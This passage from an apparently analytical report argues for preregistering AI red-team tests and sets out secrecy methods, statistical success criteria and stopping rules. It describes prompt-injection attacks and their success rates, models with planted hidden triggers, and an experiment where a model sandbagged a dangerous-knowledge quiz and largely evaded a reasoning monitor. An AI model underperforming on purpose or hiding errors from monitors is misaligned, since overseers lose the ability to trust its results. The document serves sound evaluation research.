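The testing software can change too, as it did when an update reversed the order of two Claude models on a virology test. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run controlled trials of how AI affects human performance. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, they list "versioned evaluation infrastructure" among the emerging solutions to the problems these people face. In a registration, this would mean recording the versions of both the software and the model.

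### Why some plans have to stay secret

A detailed plan for a biological weapons test may describe a route to a weapon. The AI Security Institute notes that working out how an AI model could lead to a disaster often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm. Even the plan for the fraud test would show scammers which tricks the developer thinks are promising and, by omission, which ones it isn't looking for.

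Publishing the test material can also spoil the test. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may learn the questions in a public plan before the test. It would then score higher than it should on a test of knowledge. If the test is of safeguards, the model might look safer than it is because it has learned to refuse those particular requests but still complies with similar ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. An outside evaluator also has to keep its material from the developer, which is why the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests.

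Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, but companies will insist on it. Competitors who saw an entry for "release candidate 3" would know that a new model is close. The AI Security Institute uses code names for companies and for each pre-release test, and a registry could do the same until the model comes out.

Most of a registration can still be public. In the fraud example, only the scenarios, the grading instructions and perhaps the name of the second AI model need protection. The developer could publish the form and keep the attachments secret. For a biological test it might have to hide more, but it could still publish the number of testers, the hours and the success criterion.

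### Three ways to keep a plan secret

With **delayed publication**, the registry holds the full plan and publishes it later. Scientists already do this on the Open Science Framework, a popular registry where a plan can stay hidden until the researchers release it. A red-team registry shouldn't leave that choice to the developer, who could keep an awkward plan hidden forever. It could publish the plan automatically on the day the model is released, or after a fixed number of months if the model is never released. This works well for commercial secrets but not for information that will still be dangerous in a year. The test questions also eventually become public, so the developer needs new ones for the next model.

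**Deposit with a government institute** suits the most dangerous plans. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of this for reports, in which the developer leaves out sensitive details, gives them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body. Governments also have some experience keeping test material secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests models on data that their developers can't see.

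Unlike any technical method, an institute can read a secret plan and judge whether it is specific enough to be useful. But the public has to trust that judgment, and the institute may not be able to disclose much about it. Britain's AI Security Institute can't publish all of its own results because they often contain sensitive material. A collection of every company's attack plans would also be a tempting target for spies and criminals. On October 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute described recent security improvements to its testing of advanced models "and the work that remains". American or Chinese companies may also not want to give such plans to the British government.

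A **cryptographic commitment** lets a developer prove later what its plan was without showing it to anyone now. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. The developer would use it as follows:

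1. It finishes the plan and saves it as a file, *m*.
2. It generates a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the two and computes the fingerprint, *c* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*).
4. It sends *c* to the registry, which publishes it with the date. The plan stays with the developer.
5. It runs the test.
6. It reveals *r* and *m*, either to everyone or to a trusted checker, who computes the fingerprint again. If the result matches *c*, the plan is the one that the developer had on the registered date.

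The random number *r* stops outsiders from working out the plan by guessing. Suppose an outsider knows everything in the fraud plan except the success criterion, which must be a number from 0 to 80. Without *r*, the outsider could write out all 81 possible plans, compute their fingerprints in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. If *r* is 256 bits long, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values to try for each plan, far too many to search.

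To cheat, the developer would need two different plans with the same fingerprint, so that it could reveal whichever one suited the result. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 followed by 38 zeros. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same fingerprint for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, which are the ones the AEA RCT Registry lists for its documents. This weakness matters little there because the registry holds the documents themselves, but it would matter a lot in a registry that held only fingerprints.

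A developer can also compute a separate fingerprint for each attachment, using a new random number for each one. It could then reveal the grading instructions to everyone and the scenarios only to a checker. The method works for results as well as plans. *Gubernaut* used fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered its transcripts after the judging.

Commitments are easy to make, and they don't require the developer to trust anyone with its plan. But nobody can judge a sealed plan until the developer opens it, because a fingerprint of the words "cybersecurity testing" looks just like the fingerprint of a careful 40-page protocol. If the plan is too dangerous to publish, someone trustworthy still has to read it at the end. The most dangerous tests therefore need both methods. The developer publishes the fingerprint and gives the file to an institute, whose staff can assess the plan but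 can't replace it without someone noticing.

### Why the registry has to count the entries

A commitment proves that a plan existed on a certain date and hasn't been altered since, but not that the plan was the only one. Someone could seal a different election forecast in each of ten envelopes, then open only the correct one after the election and appear to have predicted the result.

A developer could do the same with a single test. Before the fraud test, it seals ten plans that differ only in their success criterion. The first allows no harmful campaigns, the second allows at most one, and so on up to nine. If the testers get harmful help in four campaigns, the developer opens the plan that allowed four and reports a pass. The plan's date is genuine and its matching fingerprint shows that it wasn't altered, but the developer could have claimed a pass for almost any result.

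It could also seal a separate plan for each of ten test batteries, then unseal only the plan for the battery that found the fewest problems. This would mislead readers as badly as having no registration.

Both tricks fail if people can see how many entries there are. The registry should number entries in order and publish the developer, the model or its code name, the general kind of harm and the date for each one, even if the plan is sealed. A reader who saw ten entries for one fraud test and only one opened plan would then know to ask about the other nine. The registry should also set a deadline for each entry, and publicly mark the entry as overdue if the developer hasn't reported a result or explained why there isn't one by then. The system card would state the totals, for example that the developer registered 12 tests of the model, reported 11 and abandoned one because a contractor withdrew.

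The count of sealed plans is useful only if it includes all of them. A developer can post a plan's fingerprint on social media or its own website as easily as in a registry, and then mention it only if the result is good. Readers should give no credit for a plan sealed elsewhere unless the registry also lists it. Whoever opens an entry also has to read the whole file, because one sealed document could contain ten alternative plans.

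A complete list of trials can be useful even when results are missing. Oostrom calculated what share of registered antidepressant trials had results, which was possible only because the registry also listed the trials that companies never published. A list of red-team tests would allow the same calculation for each AI developer. It would still omit any test that the developer ran without registering it, and finding those would require access to the developer's computer logs.

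## Success criteria and what a clean result can show

The invented fraud test still has no success criterion. Suppose the developer leaves that field blank, runs its 80 campaigns, and finds that testers got harmful help in four of them. It can pass the model by arguing that 95% of campaigns were harmless, that the previous model did worse, or that no single answer gave a scammer everything he needed. If testers had gotten harmful help in 12 campaigns, it could still argue that most of the advice is on the web. These arguments may all be true and relevant, but a developer that picks its argument after seeing the result can pass almost any model.

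A recent test of political manipulation shows how much the criterion matters. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run influence campaigns on a simulated social network. The model scored 28.5 and 29.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, within the range Anthropic associates with "Tier 2", its threshold for models that can run such campaigns almost unaided. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and Claude models had played the people being manipulated. Both are good reasons, but Anthropic knew about the simulated people before it ran the test. If success against them can't show that a model has reached Tier 2, no score on this test could have shown it. Registering a criterion would have made that clear from the start.

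### Three kinds of criterion

An upper bound on a harm rate is a claim such as "fewer than 1% of these requests get harmful help". To register one, the developer states the rate, the confidence level, the number of trials, what counts as a trial, where the prompts come from, and how many harmful results the model may produce and still pass.

A developer may instead want to show an improvement over an earlier model. It then has to name the exact version of that model, run both models on the same prompts with the same grader, and state the smallest difference that would count as an improvement. It can't just copy the earlier model's score from an old system card. OpenAI warns that such scores are generally not comparable because its graders and datasets keep changing. The prompts also have to be fair to both models. OpenAI acknowledges that its fixed set of jailbreaks was bound to make its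 past models look worse than GPT-6 Astra, because it built the set with attackers it had told to break those past models.

Comparing models also requires many prompts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

The third kind of criterion is that a model lacks a capability, for example that it can't replace a leading weapons specialist however hard people try to make it. One reproducible success refutes this claim, but failures don't establish it because a better prompt or tool might have worked, so OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound. The developer has to register who will try, for how long and with what tools, along with some evidence that the test would detect the capability in a model that had it.

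### What zero failures means

The chance of a clean battery of 300 prompts, 0.99³⁰⁰, is one case of a general formula. If *p* is the true harm rate and *n* is the number of independent prompts, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 59% chance of getting through all of them without a harmful response (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594). Reducing the chance of missing the problem to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, ten times as many as for a harm rate of 1 in 100.

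The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result. The developer looks for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057.

Zero harms in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about 1 in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this bound.

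Developers could easily print this bound next to every perfect score. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 300 harmful requests about elections and reports that the model handled 100% of them harmlessly on its consumer website, but gives no margin of error. The true failure rate on such requests could still be about 1%. For the same model without the website's standing instructions, Anthropic reports 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points, with one apparent failure. The perfect score probably has no margin because a common formula for the margin gives zero when there are no failures.

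### A criterion for the fraud test

Suppose the developer of the fraud test wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of campaigns get harmful help. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the chance of three or fewer harmful campaigns out of 80 would be 3.5%, and the chance of four or fewer would be 8.8%. The developer should therefore enter three harmful campaigns as the maximum for a pass.

This criterion is also reasonably fair to good models. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass about 92% of the time, but one with a rate of 5% would pass only 43% of the time, even though 5% is well under the limit. A developer that wants such models to pass more often needs to run more campaigns.

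The calculation also shows which claims the test cannot support. A test of 80 campaigns gives an upper bound of 3.7% even if none of them is harmful. A developer that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs 299 clean campaigns, and it is better to learn this before paying the testers.

### Tests that can't tell safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur's main contribution is a way to calculate how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Suppose that a model is either unsafe or acceptably safe. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial elicits harmful behaviour from an unsafe model, *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe model, and *n* the number of independent trials. (In adaptive testing, one trial is a whole campaign.) An unsafe model produces a clean result with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ and a safe one with probability (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the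 likelihood ratio of a clean result:

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The odds that the model is unsafe after the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The table applies the formula to rates Kaur chose as illustrations. The last column assumes a 50% chance, before the test, that the model was unsafe.

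| Test | *n* | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Λ | Chance that the model is unsafe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, common harm | 520 prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| Benchmark, rare harm | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| Campaign that separates the two kinds of model well | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Campaigns that barely separate them | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 12% |
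| Campaigns that don't separate them | 5 campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models. Failures happen by chance and are equally likely with either kind of model, so a clean result is not evidence that the model is safe, despite the attack's high success rate. This could happen in the fraud test if the graders marked any description of how banks contact customers as harmful. A developer that reports only the success rate against unsafe models hides this problem, because readers also need the rate against safe models to detect it.

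A single good campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts aimed at a rare harm. But Kaur disagrees with people who consider benchmarks nearly worthless, because a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence when the harm is common. Even one harmful response would then point towards safety, since a model with a 1% harm rate would have produced about five. Zero harmful responses is therefore not always the right success criterion to preregister.

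### Positive controls

To calculate Λ, a developer has to estimate *q*₁ by running the test on a positive control, a model that definitely has the dangerous behaviour. If the fraud testers can't get harmful help even from a model that gives it freely, the test is broken. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost none report how often their tests detect them.

Tests of safeguards can use the same model with its safeguards off as a control. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios that contained hidden malicious instructions, with ten attempts in each. No attempt succeeded with the full safeguards on, but 29 succeeded with them off, so the clean result is some evidence that the safeguards work. However, all 29 came from ten scenarios. In the other 100, the attacks failed even without the safeguards, so those scenarios provide little information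 about whether the safeguards work.

Testing for hidden bad behaviour is harder because there may be no natural example. Researchers therefore train "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted flaw. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to mice with induced diseases in medical research, and gives the example of a hidden trigger that makes a model behave harmfully. A crude model organism can make a test look better than it is because its flaw is obvious. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should show the planted behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities. Several earlier projects it reviews reported only on the behaviour.

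Controls matter for capability tests too. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra sets of five candidate proteins and asked it to pick the ones that bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, although its predecessor had scored 7.6%. OpenAI had set the threshold at 30%, based on an expert survey and its own staff's judgement. Without a person or program that can do the task, it is hard to tell whether Astra lacked the skill or the test failed to detect it. OpenAI is retiring the test.

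A positive control also can't rule out that the real model recognises the test and holds back. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without such instructions, but if a model did, the control would make the test look more sensitive than it was.

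### Prompts that resemble each other

All these formulas assume independent trials, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result then rises from 0.57% to very roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends also reporting an interval from a model that handles the dependence directly.

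Anthropic's browsing test shows how much dependence between attempts can matter. If its 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would give an upper bound of about 0.27% on the success rate. If the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 110 trials, and the bound would be 2.7%. The right bound is somewhere in between, and the results without safeguards suggest considerable clustering. The 29 successes in those results came from only ten scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have spread them across about 26.

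The fraud test has the same weakness, because 16 testers each work through the same five scenarios. The developer should register how it will adjust for this. Otherwise, it could choose whichever adjustment gives the better bound.

### How strict to be

A test can fail a safe model or pass an unsafe one, and the right threshold depends on how much worse the second mistake is. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let *O*₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model is worth the risk only if the odds after the test are at most 1/*L*. Since those odds are *O*₀ × Λ, a clean result is good enough only if

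Λ ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*₀).

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of a clean result if the model is unsafe divided by the probability if it is safe, must be 0.01 or less. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at that threshold, the developer needs 915 prompts with no harmful responses. For rates a hundred times lower, it needs 92,097. If the regulator considered an unsafe release only ten times as bad as a delay, the developer would need about half as many prompts. A test for bioweapons help should therefore have a much stricter criterion than a test for rude jokes.

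A developer that is already confident in its model can enter low odds into the formula and give itself an easier test. Registering *L* and *O*₀ lets outsiders see the chosen values and recalculate the result with their own, though it doesn't settle what the values should be.

### The limits of Kaur's framework

Kaur's mathematics is old and simple, as Kaur acknowledges, but its inputs are uncertain. Published harm rates for advanced models are scarce. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder than estimating *q*₁, because the developer needs a model it already knows is acceptably safe, and the purpose of the test was to find out whether a model is safe. If the developer can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, it can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from a clean result. Real models can also have many different harm rates, so the ratio depends on which two the developer compares.

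A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some of this difference is to be expected, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

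Some harms are too rare for this approach. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 70,000. No one knows whether weapons-related harms are that rare. In its system card, Anthropic likewise describes some behaviours as too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise. For such behaviours, a developer should register that a clean result won't count as proof of safety and name the other evidence it will rely on.

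Kaur proposes four reforms. Developers would preregister the harms they test for, the harm rates they aim to detect, their sampling methods and their decision criteria. They would report the claim that each result supports, with its error bounds, rather than only that they saw no harm. Independent bodies would keep private sets of test prompts, and outside evaluators would judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim. This outside review deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer can follow a registered plan and still learn nothing if the test is weak.

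### Numbers in current system cards

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra come close to registered numerical criteria. Four of the tests concern its "High" threshold, for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI took the tests' numerical thresholds from the scores of human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
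|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as High. Its raw scores were above the threshold on only two, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, as it did in previous system cards, which is the cautious choice. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card whether two out of four would have been enough. A registration would need a rule for combining the tests as well as a threshold for each.

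The numbers for OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold are less settled. Astra fell short on all four current tests, so OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical in biology. For the three new tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the thresholds as it learns more, which is reasonable if it does so before testing the next model.

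Anthropic also publishes numbers, but it doesn't base its rulings on them alone. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 0.80 benchmark on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks and beat three quarters of the human participants at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic still ruled that the model fell short of CB-2, because it considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient. In June, Anthropic had described the same ruling on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

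According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model meets its criterion for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. But outsiders can't check either part, because Anthropic judges replacement mainly from its staff's experience of using the model and has redacted many of its measures of research speed.

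Loosely worded criteria don't always lead to lenient rulings. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" and "hardened" leave plenty of room for argument, but OpenAI still ruled that Astra had met the criterion.

Vague criteria are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Some companies have since revised their policies. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. Under their commitments,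 people should be able to assess whether a model has breached these thresholds.

### Registering a judgement

Anthropic is probably right that no single number can determine whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. But a developer can preregister how that judgement will be made by naming the judges, the questions they will answer and the rule for reaching a decision from their answers.

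For CB-2, Anthropic could name its panel before the test and list the transcripts and scores each expert will see. Its existing 0–4 scale for how much the model helped already has suitable questions. The rule might be that the model counts as CB-2 if any expert gives it a 4 or the median score in either field reaches 3. The experts would submit their scores before discussing them, and Anthropic would publish every score in the system card with a short reason.

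Mythos 5.1's biology scores, with a median of 2 and no 4s, would have passed under this rule. Its chemistry scores might have failed. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3 on the scale, so the median was probably 3. Anthropic might reply that a 3 is too low to show that the model could replace a world-leading specialist, and it may well be right, but it would have to decide that before seeing the scores.

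The wording of the questions also matters. In a sample entry from McCaslin and colleagues, the worrying result is a model that offers PhD-level advice on specialised laboratory techniques in an accessible form. An expert can answer yes or no much more consistently when asked whether a model does this than when asked whether it is dangerous.

The plan should also define an inconclusive result and say what the developer will do if it gets one, since Anthropic's manipulation test was inconclusive. The developer might promise to keep the stricter safeguards until it has a better test. It could reserve the right to overrule the panel, as long as it reports the panel's verdict and explains its own decision.

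### Easy thresholds

A serious objection to fixing criteria in advance is that companies may choose ones they are sure to meet. The fraud developer could allow 20 harmful campaigns out of 80, and a model that gives harmful help 20% of the time would pass about nine times in ten. Less obviously, it could allow no harmful responses but test only 20 prompts. A model with a 5% harm rate would then have a 36% chance of passing.

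Without registration, developers can still choose easy thresholds, and can do so after seeing the results. Registration at least lets outsiders work out from the plan alone how bad a model could be and still pass. They can also compare developers' thresholds. On SecureBio's virology exam, OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert in the top fifth, while Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1%. Current models score well above both, but a weaker one could have scored between them.

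Stelling and colleagues point out that published criteria also make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. They particularly criticize companies that measure their risks relative to competitors', because the whole industry could then become less safe without any company breaching a threshold.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety when setting thresholds, comparing the model's help with what people could do without it, and involving outsiders in choosing the threshold. A registration form could ask how the developer did each of these, but the developer could still answer badly.

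Anthropic's DNA-screening test shows that a criterion can be published and still be weak. To reach even "low concern", a model has to meet all five grading criteria for all ten viruses on at least one method. A model that did this for nine viruses would officially raise no concern, though most people would find that alarming. Mythos 5.1 managed one, so the weakness made no difference this time. Readers can spot the weakness because Anthropic published the criterion, but a registry would have accepted it anyway. To get it changed, somebody with influence over the developer would have to read it and object.

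## Stopping rules for attacks

The fraud test's limit of three harmful campaigns only works if the developer runs all 80. A model that gives harmful help in 10% of campaigns has a 12% chance of giving none in the first 20. If the developer could stop there, it could report a perfect record. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, although they are usually tempted to stop a trial because an effect has appeared, not because none has.

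### Repeated looks in clinical trials

The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains that researchers shouldn't keep giving patients a treatment once another is clearly better, so they have good reason to check a clinical trial's results before it ends. But each check is another chance to mistake a random difference between treatments for a real one.

If researchers check the results of a trial of an ineffective drug five times at equal intervals, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, they have about a 14% chance of declaring that the drug has an effect. The chance would be 23% if the checks were independent, but each one includes the data from earlier checks. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of this kind in 1969. McPherson later showed that ten checks raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each check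 brings it back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the checks in the trial's protocol.

More frequent checking makes the problem worse. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, an article on comparing two versions of a website, gives a false-positive rate of 26.1% for testing significance after every observation. With no limit on the sample size, a researcher who kept testing would eventually get a significant result from a useless drug.

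Group-sequential designs solve this by dividing the permitted 5% error among a planned number of looks. With five looks, researchers can use a threshold of about 1.6% each time. They can also set very strict thresholds at first and save most of the permitted error for the end. In one popular design, the threshold rises from about 0.0005% at the first look to 4.1% at the fifth. A trial then stops early only if the result is overwhelming, and the final threshold is close to the 5% that would apply without earlier looks.

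Other methods remain valid whenever the tester stops, even if nobody planned when to check the results. One works like a series of bets against a claim, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The tester's score starts at 1 and changes with each bet. If the claim is true, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the tester continues, so a score of 20 is good evidence against the claim.

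A red team could use this method to test the claim that a model's harm rate is 1% or more. Each harmless response multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each harmful one divides it by ten. These factors are the probability of the response at a harm rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. If the prompts are independent, the score reaches 20 after 332 harmless responses in a row. A test of fixed length needs 299, so being able to stop at any time requires 33 more prompts. Each harmful response adds about 254 more.

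### Stopping before a failure appears

An AI developer usually hopes to find no failures, so it gains by stopping a test before one appears. A drug company has the opposite incentive, because it wants to find an effect and gains by continuing until one appears.

Suppose each independent attempt to break a model's safeguards succeeds 1 time in 200. The chance that *n* attempts produce at least one success is

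1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 22% after 50 attempts and 95% after 600. A developer that stops after 50 can therefore truthfully report no successful attacks 78% of the time, while one that makes 600 attempts on the same model will almost always have a successful attack to report.

Results can influence when a team stops testing without anyone planning it. A team that finds nothing in 50 attempts may reasonably think it has done enough, while a team that finds a failure will investigate further. If the system card gives the number of attempts, readers can at least see that 50 unsuccessful ones are compatible with a success rate of more than 5%, which they can't do if the card includes only a statement that testers found no successful attacks.

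Outside testers sometimes have an incentive to keep attacking a model until they break it. Gray Swan, a security company, has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who break AI models in its public contests.

### One attempt or many

A reported attack success rate should include the number of attempts, because the rate can rise as the attacker tries more times. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI model will read. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of these attacks, and Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% for an attacker with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Most models from other companies in the comparison had rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts.

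The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In a separate test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Fable 5.1 operated a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in different scenarios. Anthropic reports both rates, 0.07% per attempt and 14% per scenario.

Readers can't reliably calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one, because the formula above assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and in real attacks they often aren't. The table compares the formula's predictions with results for three Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from Anthropic. The tests differ, so the table doesn't show which model is safest.

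| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |

The formula overestimates all three, probably because some scenarios break within a few attempts while others are much harder and may never break. The kind of attack also matters. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that prompt injection can make success grow exponentially with the number of samples, instead of much more slowly.

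A single attempt can also miss a problem. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and fairly old model. An AI grader found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests when they sent each 100 times. One of the researchers read the answers and put that share at roughly 42%.

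More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. In the same experiment, a crude grader that only checked for refusal wording counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because the model had produced some incoherent text.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story with one that keeps rewording it. The rewording attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could generate up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. With up to five answers each, the story attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The researchers had also cut the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the number of answers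 may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend reporting the stopping rule and, where possible, a curve showing how success rises with the number of attempts.

Few developers publish attack results at several attempt counts. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in mid-2026 and found such results for prompt injection only from Anthropic. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts. In an August update, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 of them would succeed more than half the time. If the successes all came from a few weak scenarios, the attacker's success rate over 20 attempts could be close to 4%. The average alone doesn't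 show which is closer to the truth.

### Fixed budgets, first failures and release dates

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on attempts or hours. A limit on attempts suits automated attackers, but people may spend a whole morning on one idea, so a limit on hours suits them better. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests in its 74 hours with Fable 5.1, while another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts. Readers can tell little from these similar totals about how much thought went into each request. A plan for human testers should therefore specify both hours and a minimum number of attempts.

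A fixed budget can run out just as a tester is making progress. The plan could let testers continue past the budget but forbid the developer from stopping them early. The system card would then report both the result at the planned end and the final result, because a developer could otherwise lower a high attack success rate by adding attempts that the model easily resists.

Another rule is to stop at the first confirmed failure. This suits testing a claim that a model can't do something at all, and it saves expert time. But testers learn little about how common failures are or how many kinds there are. If 1 in 200 attacks succeeds on average, testers have a 22% chance of finding a failure within 50 attempts. If they find one, stop, and divide one failure by the number of attempts, they will report a rate at least four times too high.

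The rule also needs an upper limit, or testing a very safe model would never end. It must also specify who confirms a candidate failure and what happens if they reject it. Anthropic rejected all 11 of Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks. If testing had stopped at the first candidate, the later rejection would have left Anthropic with a clean result from a much shorter test. Testers should resume with the rest of their budget whenever the developer or a referee rejects a candidate.

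Testing can also stop when the model is released. This is realistic, since companies plan launches around competitors and customers, but it is the weakest rule because the developer controls the date. The developer can shorten the test by giving testers access late, or by moving the release forward after a few days with few successful attacks. A developer that has to work to a deadline should also register a minimum budget, and report the test as incomplete if testers don't reach it.

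### When new kinds of failure become rare

A red team looking for as many different failures as possible might prefer to stop when it rarely finds anything new. Software testers face the same choice when they use fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of inputs to other software to find bugs, because a fuzzer can run forever. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program's code in 15 minutes.

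A more precise version uses the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts and gets 40 failures of 12 different kinds. Six of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

6 / 40 = 15%.

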